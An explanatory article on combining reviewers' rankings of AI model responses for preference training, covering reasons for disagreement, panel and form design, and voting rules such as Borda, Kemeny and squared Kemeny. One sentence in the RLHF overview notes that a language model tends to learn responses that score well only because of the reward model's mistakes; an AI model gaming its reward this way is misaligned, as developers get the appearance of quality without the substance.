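# Combining reviewers' rankings of AI model responses without hiding their disagreement

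## How one consensus ranking can hide a divided panel

People who build AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, often need to know which of several responses to the same prompt is best. A program can check a sum or a piece of code, but no simple program can settle whether advice to a sick person is safe or whether a refusal is too curt, so developers ask people. A reviewer (also called a rater, annotator or labeller in research papers) reads a prompt and several model responses, then ranks the responses. The examples here rank responses from safest to riskiest, so a reviewer who writes ABCD thinks A is the safest and D is the riskiest.

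A panel is the group of reviewers who judge the same responses to the same prompt. Their rankings seldom match, but training or grading a model with them generally requires a single ordering, called a consensus ranking. Combining many rankings into one is an old problem in voting theory, and it also arises in biology when several methods rank the same genes. Every way of combining rankings loses some information, which for AI responses may include the fact that four of nine reviewers thought a response was dangerous.

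### What developers do with the rankings

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and that there is rarely a single correct text for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. An alternative to collecting these preferences is to use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a response. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the dominant forms of supervision where nobody can check answers automatically. Leading laboratories still use preferences. For example, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training material.

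The best-known use of these rankings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. People rank a model's outputs; the developer combines the rankings if several people judged the same output; the developer uses the combined rankings to train a reward model; and the reward model is used to train the language model. A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, which rates how good a response is. In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of response that score well more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because without it the language model tends to learn responses that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes.

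To get from human choices to scores, most developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every response a hidden score r and makes the chance of a choice depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

When responses A and B have equal scores, the chance that a reviewer chooses A is one half. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises it to about 73%, and a gap of 2 to about 88%. Training finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Liu and colleagues note that the standard form of the model assumes all reviewers share one preference mechanism, which means that two reviewers who choose differently still had the same chance of choosing A.

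Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a fixed reference copy of the model. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry model and its assumption about reviewers. Both methods usually work on pairs, so a developer who has the ranking ABCD splits it into six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, and C over D.

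### Why reviewers disagree

Reviewers often disagree even on everyday requests. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgements behind two public datasets. Reviewers favoured opposite responses in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and in 24% of those in HelpSteer2. These figures exclude cases in which nobody had more than a slight preference. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the samples with high disagreement. Most of the divergence came from things like length, format and vague prompts. A mistake in a response played a part in 14% of the MultiPref examples and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Some reviewers may have missed the mistake, and others may have forgiven it.

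For safety judgements it helps to separate four causes, because the cure differs.

A slip is a judgement the reviewer would take back on a second look. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) gives the misclick as a clear example. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a reviewer who scored a response that merely repeated the prompt at 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another; the 47 looks like careless reading. Another reviewer gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. That reviewer may simply have had no opinion to report, but the effect on a ranking is much the same. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and favoured the same side in only 51 of 75 cases. They repeated their choice 74% of the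 time when they had first called one response "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the disagreement in any panel therefore comes from individual reviewers judging inconsistently.

Unclear instructions can lead two careful reviewers to different judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one reviewer may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Asking each reviewer twice won't reveal this difference, because each sticks to the same reading. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety example from DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. Some raters marked a response unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject after a harmful remark instead of objecting to it. Experts had labelled such responses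 safe, and the written policy didn't clearly say whether changing the subject was enough.

**Unequal knowledge.** In *Evaluation of the reliability and risks of ChatGPT-4o*, Çağlar, Özdemir Kaçer and colleagues (2025) showed ten chatbot answers about children's coughs to 32 general paediatricians and 32 paediatric lung specialists. The generalists gave the answer on how to stop a child coughing at night a median danger score of 4 out of 10, while the specialists gave it 8. The difference is less clear than the medians suggest, because only 8 of the 32 specialists said something was wrong with that answer, and Çağlar and colleagues say some of the differences between physicians may reflect live clinical controversies. People without medical training can miss even more. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found that lay participants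 rated AI answers that physicians had judged inaccurate about as highly as doctors' answers.

**Different values or tolerance of risk.** Reviewers who know the same facts may still want different things from a response. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot responses about mental health. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where one might most hope for agreement. In interviews, they described different clinical philosophies, including one that prioritized safety and another that prioritized keeping the person engaged.

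Oesterling and colleagues divide the causes of disagreement in a similar way, but without a separate category for knowledge. They match each cause to a remedy: better training and quality control for failures in carrying out the task, clearer wording for ambiguity, and deliberation for a conflict of values. When reviewers differ in knowledge, the remedy is presumably to ask those who know. These categories overlap. For example, clarifying whether deflection counts as safe requires deciding how much a chatbot owes a person who says something hateful, which is a question of values.

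A bigger panel helps with only part of this problem. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic variation. Random errors tend to cancel as reviewers are added, but doubling the number of both specialists and lay people leaves the division between the two groups unchanged. Even errors from carelessness may not cancel fully. In one dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the reviewers rated content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half.

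### Counting the distance between two rankings

The usual measure of how far apart two reviewers are is the Kendall distance, which is the number of pairs of responses that their rankings put in opposite order. For example, the rankings ABCD and ACDB agree on four of the six pairs, since both put A ahead of B, C and D, and both put C ahead of D. ABCD puts B ahead of C and D, while ACDB puts B behind them, so they disagree on the other two pairs and the distance is 2.

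This distance is also the fewest swaps of neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. Turning ABCD into ACDB takes two swaps, B with C and then B with D. Identical rankings are at distance 0. For four responses, the largest possible distance is 6, between a ranking and its reverse.

### Two panels, one ordering

Suppose someone with flu asks a chatbot what to take for sleep, and nine reviewers rank four responses. Response A recommends one medicine, tells the reader to check the label and says when to call a doctor. Response C advises little beyond rest and fluids. Response D suggests a large whisky. Response B is warm, well laid out and the best written of the four, but it recommends a full dose of paracetamol together with a night-time cold and flu sachet. Many such sachets already contain paracetamol, so a reader who follows B could take a double dose all night, and too much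 paracetamol damages the liver.

In the split panel, four of the nine reviewers are pharmacists, who notice the problem with B and rank it last (ACDB). The other five think B is a sensible answer and rank it second (ABCD).

Nine other reviewers, the scattered panel, rank four responses to a more routine question, how to treat a blister from new shoes. None of these responses contains a trap. D doesn't mention that the needle should be clean, C is slightly vague, and A and B are both fine. Three reviewers rank them ABCD, two rank them BACD, and one each chooses ACBD, ABDC, BADC and CABD. They produce six different rankings, compared with the split panel's two, but none of them ranks B last.

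| Pair | Split panel | Scattered panel |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 9–0 | 6–3 |
| A over C | 9–0 | 8–1 |
| A over D | 9–0 | 9–0 |
| B over C | 5–4 | 7–2 |
| B over D | 5–4 | 9–0 |
| C over D | 9–0 | 7–2 |

Taking the majority on each pair gives ABCD for both panels. ABCD is also the Kemeny ranking of both, meaning the ordering with the smallest total Kendall distance to the panel's nine rankings. That total is 8 for both panels: in the split panel, the four pharmacists are each at distance 2 from ABCD, while in the scattered panel, four reviewers are at distance 1 and two are at distance 2. Because the totals are equal, the Mallows model, which describes the spread around a central ranking with one number, gives both panels the same number.

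However, the eight dissenting votes in the scattered panel are spread across four pairs, mostly between neighbours in the ordering, while all eight in the split panel involve B.

Bradley–Terry scores fit the scattered panel but not the split one. Score gaps add up along a chain of responses, so the odds multiply. In the scattered panel, A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 7 to 2, which predicts that A should beat C by 7 to 1. The actual count is 8 to 1, about as close as nine reviewers can come. In the split panel, B is nearly level with both C and D, at 5 to 4 in each case, so C and D would need equal scores. But all nine reviewers put C ahead of D. No set of scores can reproduce those counts, because the reviewers hold two different opinions of B and the model gives B a single score.

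A model trained only on the consensus ranking gets no information about the panel's disagreement. The ranking ABCD produces the same six pairwise labels whichever panel it came from, and in the flu case two of those labels train the model to prefer the double dose to harmless advice and to whisky. Training on every individual vote may not fix this. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels and on all the separate judgements. With both methods, the models favoured one response about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed.

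How much the split matters depends partly on the reviewers' role. Coyne separates three roles. Reviewers may apply the designers' judgement to new cases on their behalf, supply evidence about some fact, or decide with their own authority as a representative sample of the public. If nine people were deciding how blunt a chatbot should be, a 5–4 majority could fairly count as a decision. But the contents of a cold remedy are a matter of fact, and the four pharmacists have better evidence about them than the other five reviewers. The pair counts show that B divides the panel, but not that the four have better evidence. A quarrel over values or a badly worded instruction could have produced the same 5–4 split.

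Someone who receives only the ordering ABCD cannot tell whether the reviewers disagreed just about the order of adjacent responses or whether nearly half of them thought B, ranked second, was the most dangerous response. A developer must therefore report more than the ordering.

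## Collecting rankings so that disagreement can be seen

A report can show disagreement among reviewers only if it was recorded when their rankings were collected. If the nine reviewers of the flu answers had talked it over and handed in one ordering, no later analysis could have recovered the four pharmacists' rankings. Whether disagreement gets recorded depends on choices made when someone designs the form that reviewers fill in. Most of these choices take little effort to get right at that point, but a developer who gets them wrong can usually fix the problem only by asking people again.

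### What OpenAI asked a thousand people

A large public example is the data behind *Collective alignment* (2025), for which OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave. Participants had to read English but could write their reasons in their own language. The prompts were ones where how a model should respond is debatable, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, or how a manager can legally avoid hiring women. Models wrote four responses to each prompt, mostly to express different opinions, and each person judged between 5 and 20 prompts.

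Reviewers first flagged any response they found unacceptable because it was unsafe or extremely poor, and explained why. They then ranked the four responses by personal preference, and again by what would be best for the world, giving a written reason for each ranking. They also said how important the question was, how likely they were to ask it themselves, and whether it had a single correct answer. Finally, they rated and wrote criteria for a good response, which *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later turned into a scoring method. The published data contain 18,384 of these assessments, by 1,012 people on 1,078 prompts, or about 17 reviewers per prompt.

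One of the prompts asks whether people should stop eating beef. Response A lists the considerations and leaves the decision to the reader, B stresses personal freedom, C defends beef as part of many cultures, and D tells people to stop because cows suffer. Fourteen reviewers ranked the four responses, and eight gave the same ranking by personal preference as for the world. One of the others nearly reversed their ranking, from CBAD by personal preference to ADBC for the world, which flips five of the six pairs. This reviewer wrote that they dislike orders from a model, but thought A was best for the world because it takes no side and C was worst because it seemed irrelevant.

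If the form had asked only which response was better, some people would have answered the first question and others the second, and the difference would have looked like disagreement. Safety panels run the same risk, because "safest" could mean safest for the person who wrote the prompt or safest if a million people received the same answer.

### How many reviewers, and whether they judge alone

Xu and colleagues point out that major public preference datasets have either one annotator per item or one combined label. Neither kind can show disagreement. Collecting rankings from two reviewers can still miss it. If the people a developer could ask are divided like the split panel, with four in nine ranking B last, two reviewers drawn at random would be on opposite sides about half the time, and three would include both sides about three-quarters of the time.

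Detecting rarer objections takes many more reviewers. If one person in ten would notice a danger that everyone else misses, the chance that a panel includes at least one such person is 27% with three reviewers, 61% with nine and 83% with 17. A lone objector might have misclicked, and the chance of having two or more such people among 17 reviewers is only about 52%.

Small panels also measure a split poorly. With nine reviewers, a share near one half has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, so a 5–4 vote could come from a population that clearly prefers either response. With 17 reviewers, the standard error is still 12 points.

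More reviewers per prompt means fewer prompts for the same money. After the first five prompts, OpenAI paid participants $30 for each further one, including the written reasons and criteria, so 17 reviewers at that rate cost $510 per prompt. Starting with three reviewers and adding more wherever they disagree or somebody raises a flag saves money and works for wide splits. However, 73% of the time it would miss an objection that one reviewer in ten would raise, because none of the first three would raise it. Where a missed danger would be serious, it seems better to fix a larger panel in advance.

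The count means little unless the reviewers judge separately. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had 17 pairs of graduate students rank the harmfulness of three small models' responses, which left rankings for 984 prompts after cleaning. Each pair could work independently, reach a consensus on everything, or agree on the first few cases and then carry on. Every pair submitted only one set of ranks per prompt, so the data don't record any disagreement within a pair. Part of the students' grade depended on how well a sample of their rankings agreed with two graders, which gave them a reason to guess what the graders would think.

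No two pairs had the same prompts, either, so a pair that called few responses harmful may have been lenient or may have drawn mild prompts. In the DICES data, every rater judged the same conversations, so an unusually strict rater stands out.

The missing second rankings weaken the study's main comparison. Atil and colleagues concluded that larger models could not yet replace human raters. The best of these models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.60 against the students across all prompts, on a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. Nobody can say whether two students would have agreed with each other more closely. On the 85 prompts that experts re-ranked, the experts scored 0.66 against the students and Sonnet scored 0.67. Sonnet scored lower against the experts, at 0.57, so the conclusion may be right, but it depends on those 85 prompts.

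Screening can remove disagreement before collection starts. For *PLLuM*, a family of Polish language models, Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025) first had annotators judge 100 samples that already had expert labels. Only annotators who agreed with the experts often enough went on to the real task. This keeps out careless annotators, but also careful ones who see things differently from the experts, and the final dataset doesn't show that they were excluded.

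### Whole rankings or parts of them

Ranking four responses settles six pairs, and ranking ten settles 45. Long lists tire people, so designers often ask for less: only the best response, only the best and the worst, or a single comparison. What they lose depends on where the reviewers disagree. The two invented panels would answer three shorter questions like this:

| Question to each reviewer | Split panel | Scattered panel |
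|---|---|---|
| Which response is safest? | A 9 | A 5, B 3, C 1 |
| Which response is riskiest? | D 5, B 4 | D 7, C 2 |
| Is B or C safer? | B 5, C 4 | B 7, C 2 |

When a form asks reviewers only for the safest response, the split panel is unanimous and the scattered panel looks divided, which is close to the opposite of the truth. Asking for the riskiest response reveals the disagreement over the double dose. For safety work, a form that can't ask for a full ranking should ask about the bottom of the list as well as the top.

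A developer can also discard this information after collecting it. Kocoń and colleagues had annotators rank four responses and turned each ranking into as many as six training pairs. They also built a stricter subset, in which every pair compares the top response with a random lower-ranked one. This is a reasonable way to avoid ambiguous pairs, but applied to the split panel, it would keep only pairs in which A is preferred and remove all evidence of the disagreement over B.

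Skipped items are another kind of partial ranking. The Polish annotators could discard up to 40% of ranking tasks if the prompt was vague or needed specialist knowledge they lacked. I expect the skipped prompts to include many that people would have disagreed about.

 A record of who skipped which prompt, and why, would keep some of that information.

### Ties

OpenAI's reviewers could record ties, such as C=D. Kocoń and colleagues allowed ties only in exceptional cases, and reviewers who used them too often had their work checked. Atil and colleagues banned ties between harmful responses, however close the two were.

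Banning ties causes problems when people see no difference between items. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026), three people ranked prompts in 120 sets of three by how likely a real person was to have typed them. The guidelines called for a tie when they could not separate two prompts, because forcing a choice would "manufacture signal". They used ties in 83% of their rankings, tying all three prompts in 37% and two in 46%. Language models given nearly the same guidelines used ties in only 24%.

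A form that banned ties would have forced reviewers to invent an order for the complete ties. If two reviewers who see no difference among three items each choose an order at random, their rankings will differ five times in six and disagree on half of the pairs on average, although the reviewers hold the same opinion. Chalkidis did not test a form without ties, so the study shows how common indifference can be, but not how much false disagreement a ban on ties produces. The study also involved only three volunteers, all of whom work on AI, and their task had nothing to do with safety.

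These three people agreed little even though ties were allowed. Their Kendall's W, a measure of agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.21 after correction for ties. One of them interpreted the task differently, noticing the stock phrases in the prompts built from templates but deciding not to count them as unrealistic.

Reviewers sometimes break ties in the same way rather than at random. The Polish guidelines told annotators to judge correctness and helpfulness first, then separate similar responses by secondary criteria such as fluency, safety and length. A shared tie-breaker like this creates agreement, but possibly on a quality other than the one being ranked. In the flu case, reviewers who could not separate B from C on safety might put B first because it is better written. The order on the screen can have the same effect, which is why OpenAI shuffled the responses for each prompt.

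Xu and colleagues distinguish ties from disagreement. If eight reviewers all call two responses equal, the margin (the number who prefer the first response minus the number who prefer the second) is zero. It is also zero if they split four to four. In the first case it hardly matters which response a model learns to prefer, but in the second it may matter a great deal to half the panel. A form that accepts ties distinguishes these cases. Adding a separate "I can't judge this" answer would be better still, since a reviewer who knows nothing about paracetamol may tie B and C out of ignorance.

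### Flags kept apart from the ranking

A ranking only compares responses with each other, so a response can rank first of four and still be dangerous, or rank last and still be good. Reviewers need a separate flag to record that they consider a response unacceptable.

The beef prompt shows how much a ranking leaves out. Four of the fourteen reviewers gave the same personal ranking, ABCD. Two of the four flagged only D, one flagged both C and D, and one flagged nothing. Across the whole panel, nine reviewers put D alone in last place, but three of them did not flag it.

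OpenAI's flag covers both unsafe content and very poor quality. Nine people flagged D, mostly because it tells people what to do, so a developer would be wrong to read all those flags as warnings of danger. The count is more useful if reviewers can mark "dangerous" separately from "bad".

Atil and colleagues combined the flag and the ranking in a single number. Students gave a response 0 if it was not harmful, and ranked the harmful ones from 1 (least harmful) to 3 (most harmful). As Atil and colleagues point out, the meaning of a 1 then depends on the other scores in the set. In the set 1, 2, 3 it marks the least harmful response, and in the set 0, 0, 1 it marks the most harmful. The first response may be far more harmful than the second, even though both score 1.

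This problem doesn't affect the percentages of responses the students judged harmful (58% for Mistral, 61% for MPT and 49% for StableLM), because those depend only on whether the rating was zero. The models' average ratings (1.013, 1.014 and 0.804) are harder to interpret, because a 1 didn't always mean the same thing. Asking the students whether each response was harmful, and separately asking them to put the responses in order, would have avoided the problem.

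### Reasons and reviewers

One reviewer flagged all four responses to the beef prompt. If only the flags were counted, these would be the strongest objections on the panel. But the reviewer's written reason was "we all deserve good things", which suggests that they had misunderstood the flagging step. A written reason can also keep a minority view from being dismissed. For example, if one pharmacist writes that the sachet in response B already contains paracetamol, the other reviewers can check the packet.

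Xu and colleagues cite work in which annotators' explanations helped put a disagreement in context but did not fully separate errors from real differences of opinion. Free-text explanations are also hard to count. OpenAI's reviewers each rated six ready-made criteria per prompt from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. On a prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another was that it should include the relevant Islamic context. Readers can see what this disagreement is about and debate it. But only the reviewer who added a criterion rated it, so the data can't show whether others would have supported it.

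Annotator identifiers link each person's judgements across prompts. Suppose two questions about medicines each divide a panel 5–4. If the same four people dissent both times, they may know something the others don't, or share a stricter standard. If the dissenters change, carelessness or borderline cases become more likely. Identifiers can also reveal scoring habits. For a small part of their data, Kocoń and colleagues had different annotators score the two responses to a prompt and treated the response with the higher average as preferred. That response may have scored higher only because one annotator marks more generously. They kept the annotator identifiers, which are needed to check this.

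The background details collected about reviewers should match the expected causes of disagreement. OpenAI published reviewers' age, gender, education, country, use of AI and concern about AI, and withheld the descriptions they wrote of themselves to protect their privacy. The published details could help someone look for a cultural divide, but they would not have identified the pharmacists because they don't include occupation.

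The study's data also can't support comparisons between countries on a single prompt. The study had 362 participants from the United States and ten from Japan. If the work was spread evenly, a typical prompt had about six American reviewers, and only one prompt in six had a Japanese reviewer. Comparing the two countries therefore requires pooling many prompts.

### Publishing individual rankings

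All of this is lost if the developer publishes only an average. HelpSteer2 at first published only the mean of several annotators' scores. According to Xu and colleagues, a later update added the individual annotations.

OpenAI's first analysis of its data also focused on the views participants had in common. The company had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, and found that people agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. It left disagreement among the participants to future research, which anyone can do because the individual rankings are public.

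CoVal shows how different rankings can look before and after averaging. Hitzig and colleagues scored responses by how well they met the reviewers' criteria, using either the full list for a prompt or a core of up to four compatible ones. They then recruited 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to test these scores on 140 of the prompts. Each person ranked three responses to each of up to 20 prompts: the crowd's original favourite and two new rewrites of it. When two responses had different scores, individual reviewers preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, excluding ties. Hitzig and colleagues also averaged each response's position across reviewers, the idea behind the Borda count, to get one crowd ordering per prompt. Scores based on the full lists matched that ordering on 75% of pairs, and scores based on the cores matched it on 76%.

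Averaging can make a score agree more with the crowd's ordering than with individual reviewers, even though nobody changes their mind. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer one response to another. A score that favours the same response agrees with 70 of them, the most any score can achieve on that pair, yet it counts as fully correct against the crowd's ordering. The 30 dissenters count as misses when the score is compared with individuals, but are left out when it is compared with the crowd.

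The two CoVal figures are roughly what one would expect from large minorities. Let m be the share of pairs on which the score picks the majority's favourite, and s the size of the majority, taken to be the same for every pair. Then:

match with individuals = m × s + (1 − m) × (1 − s)

With m at 0.75 and s at 0.72, this gives 0.61. A score could match the majority on three pairs in four even though 28% of reviewers disagreed with the majority on each pair. This is only an illustration, since real majorities vary in size from pair to pair.

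Some of the improvement may be real, because averaging also cancels slips. We can't tell from the 75% figure how much of the gap comes from slips and how much from real disagreement. The comparison is also inexact, because the first figure counts every reviewer's comparisons while the second weights each prompt equally. Averaging doesn't guarantee a high number either. On the four original responses, the scores matched the crowd ordering on only 61% of pairs with the full criteria and 58% with the core ones.

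Hitzig and colleagues themselves warn that when preferences are split, a single score reflects a particular compromise, and a low score may mean there was no stable target to match. An average position can also describe an opinion that nobody holds. In the split panel, B's average position is 2.9, close to third place, but five reviewers put it second and the other four put it last.

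## Choosing a rule for the consensus ranking

Hitzig and colleagues averaged positions, which is one of many ways to turn a panel's rankings into a single ordering. The choice of rule can change that ordering. Given the same nine rankings of the flu answers, some well-known rules put the double dose of paracetamol second and others put it third.

The Borda count gives a response one point for every response a reviewer ranks below it. With four responses, first place earns 3 points and last place earns none. Ordering responses by their total points across reviewers is the same as ordering them by average position.

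The Copeland rule compares responses two at a time. A response earns a point for each rival it beats by majority vote, and usually half a point for a tie.

In 1959, John Kemeny proposed two rules that compare whole orderings. The first adds up the Kendall distances and gives the Kemeny ranking. The second, squared Kemeny, squares each distance before adding, so one reviewer at distance 4 counts as much as sixteen reviewers at distance 1.

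Writing rᵢ for reviewer i's ranking and d for the Kendall distance, the four rules are:

Borda score of X = Σᵢ (number of responses that reviewer i ranks below X)

Copeland score of X = (number of responses X beats by majority) + ½ × (number X ties with)

Kemeny ranking = the ordering r with the smallest Σᵢ d(r, rᵢ)

Squared Kemeny ranking = the ordering r with the smallest Σᵢ d(r, rᵢ)²

### The four rules on the split panel

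In the split panel, five reviewers rank ABCD and the four pharmacists rank ACDB. All nine place A first and C ahead of D. Only three of the 24 possible orderings match this, and they differ only in the position of B.

| Ordering | Distance to each of the five | Distance to each of the four | Kemeny total | Squared total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 0 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| ACBD | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| ACDB | 2 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

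Kemeny returns ABCD and squared Kemeny returns ACBD. The other 21 orderings do much worse, with totals of at least 17 under Kemeny and at least 36 under squared Kemeny.

Borda also returns ACBD. A gets 27 points. B gets 10, with 2 from each of the five reviewers who put it second and none from the four pharmacists. C gets 13, with 1 from each of the five and 2 from each pharmacist, and D gets 4. Copeland returns ABCD, as Kemeny does, because A beats three rivals, B beats two, C beats one and D beats none.

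On the scattered panel, all four rules return ABCD.

No reviewer submitted the ranking ACBD. It agrees with the pharmacists on whether B is safer than C, and with the other five reviewers on whether B is safer than D. If the pharmacists are right about the sachet, Kemeny and Copeland put two pairs in the wrong order, while Borda and squared Kemeny put one in the wrong order. All four rules still rank the double dose as safer than the whisky.

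### What a minority gets

If more than half the panel submits the same ranking, Kemeny always returns it. If k of n reviewers submit the ranking R, then another ranking at distance d from R is d further than R from each of those k reviewers' rankings and at most d closer to each of the other n − k. Its total distance is therefore higher than R's by at least d × (2k − n), which is positive whenever k is more than half of n. In the split panel, 2k − n is 1, so the total for ACBD is one higher than for ABCD, and the total for ACDB is two higher.

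The minority's rankings therefore have no effect on the consensus. Kemeny would still return ABCD even if the pharmacists had ranked the responses in the reverse order.

Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, argue that this behaviour is undesirable in many settings. In their example, a user asks a booking site to sort hotels 60% by price, 30% by reviews and 10% by location. Kemeny returns the price ranking and ignores the other two. Squared Kemeny, which later researchers had almost entirely neglected, takes all three into account.

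When a panel contains only two different rankings, squared Kemeny follows each one on a share of the disputed pairs proportional to its support, rounded to a whole number. In one published example, the price and review rankings of six hotels disagree on ten pairs. With weights of 70% for price and 30% for reviews, the result follows price on seven of those pairs and reviews on three. The split panel has two disputed pairs. The pharmacists have four ninths of the support, so their share is 0.89 pairs, which rounds to one.

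Three pharmacists among the nine reviewers would also get one pair. Two would get none, and all four rules would return ABCD even though two of the nine reviewers had called B the riskiest response. A developer can easily run several rules and examine the cases where they differ, but the rules can agree even when some reviewers object.

With more than two rankings in the panel, the guarantee is weaker. Lederer and colleagues prove that if a share α of the panel gives the same ranking, squared Kemeny's result lies no further from that ranking than √((1 − α)/α) times the largest possible distance. For a share of four ninths, this limit exceeds the largest possible distance, so it guarantees nothing. For a share of 80%, it guarantees only that the result lies within half the largest possible distance. Simulations suggest that squared Kemeny typically does better than this. When three quarters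 of the rankings came from one cluster and a quarter from another, Kemeny's results fell inside the larger cluster and squared Kemeny's fell between the two.

Lederer and colleagues compare Kemeny to a median and squared Kemeny to a mean. Like other means, squared Kemeny is sensitive to outliers. Suppose eight reviewers rank four responses ABCD, and a ninth misreads the instructions and ranks the riskiest first, giving DCBA. Kemeny and Borda still return ABCD. Under squared Kemeny, ABCD scores 36 and loses to BACD, ACBD and ABDC, which each swap one pair of neighbours and tie at 33.

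Borda and Copeland lose other information. Copeland gives one point each for C's 9–0 win over D and B's 5–4 win over C. Borda totals hide the same things as average positions. For example, B would also get 10 points from eight third places and one second place. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work applying voting theory to AI training, describes Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones. Critics say this rewards blandness. It helps in the flu case, since C's advice to rest and drink fluids is bland and harmless, but it could also lower the rank of a frank answer that a minority wrongly finds shocking.

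Lederer and colleagues accept Kemeny's majority rule when a true ordering exists and each reviewer sees it imperfectly, because under the Mallows model the Kemeny ranking is the most likely true ordering. That argument holds only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, but in the flu case five people miss the same ingredient for the same reason.

One remedy is to give some reviewers more weight. If each pharmacist counts twice, Kemeny returns ACDB, with a total of 10 against 13 for ACBD and 16 for ABCD. Borda and squared Kemeny still return ACBD, so an averaging rule may still compromise even when a developer has decided to trust the pharmacists.

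### When majorities go round in a circle

Majority votes don't always produce an ordering. Suppose three reviewers rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No ordering can match all three majorities, even though each reviewer's own ranking is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

For these three reviewers, Kemeny's rule narrows the choice to the three orderings they submitted, which tie with a total distance of 4 each. The other three orderings each have a total distance of 5. A developer therefore needs to choose a tie-breaking method in advance.

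When the majorities differ in size, Kemeny can break the cycle. Suppose three reviewers rank the responses ABC, two rank them BCA and two rank them CAB. A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. Kemeny returns ABC, which has a total of 8 pairwise disagreements with the reviewers, against at least 10 for any other ordering. This ordering goes against the narrowest majority, the four reviewers who prefer C to A. Copeland gives each response one point, so all three tie.

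A rule can also return probabilities instead of an ordering. Halpern and colleagues describe the maximal lottery, a way of choosing a response at random that no single response or other mixture of responses can beat on average. With the three reviewers, it gives each response a 1/3 chance. With the seven, it gives A and C a 3/7 chance each and B a 1/7 chance. This suits a developer who wants a model to vary its answers, but someone deciding which response is too dangerous to release still needs a judgment on each one.

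A reward model can't represent a cycle either, since A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can capture a group's majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. According to *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), standard training gives all three responses in a three-way cycle the same score when there is one vote on each pair. A developer who saw those scores could mistake the reviewers' disagreement for indifference.

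Three people who ranked three responses at random would produce a cycle one time in eighteen. Cycles become more likely as the list grows, and Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that with three reviewers the probability approaches 1. Safety reviewers don't rank at random, so cycles should be rarer among them. The split panel has no cycle even though it is badly divided.

### Which properties each rule has

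Voting theorists compare rules by the properties, or axioms, that they satisfy. Four of these separate the rules or mark their common limits.

| Property | Borda | Copeland | Kemeny | Squared Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Condorcet consistency | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | No | No | No | No |

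Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, means that if every reviewer prefers X to Y, the consensus puts X ahead of Y. Both Kemeny rules satisfy it because, if an ordering instead puts Y ahead of X, swapping the two brings it closer to every reviewer's ranking. The original ordering therefore could not have had the smallest total.

A Condorcet-consistent rule must put a response first if it beats every other response by majority vote. Borda fails this test when A is removed from the split panel. B then beats both C and D by 5 to 4, so it should come first, but Borda puts C first, with 13 points to B's 10. Squared Kemeny also fails, returning CBD. Both rules violate a respected axiom here, but in doing so they keep B, the response with the double dose, out of first place.

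Reinforcement means that when a developer merges two panels that separately produced the same consensus, the combined panel should produce it too. When rules allow ties, the combined result should contain exactly the orderings that both panels selected. Copeland can fail this requirement. For example, if six reviewers split evenly among ABC, BCA and CAB, Copeland ties all three responses, which allows every ordering. If a second panel has one reviewer, who ranks ABC, then ABC is the only ordering both panels allow. But Copeland still returns a three-way tie for the combined panel, because the extra vote doesn't reverse C's majority over A.

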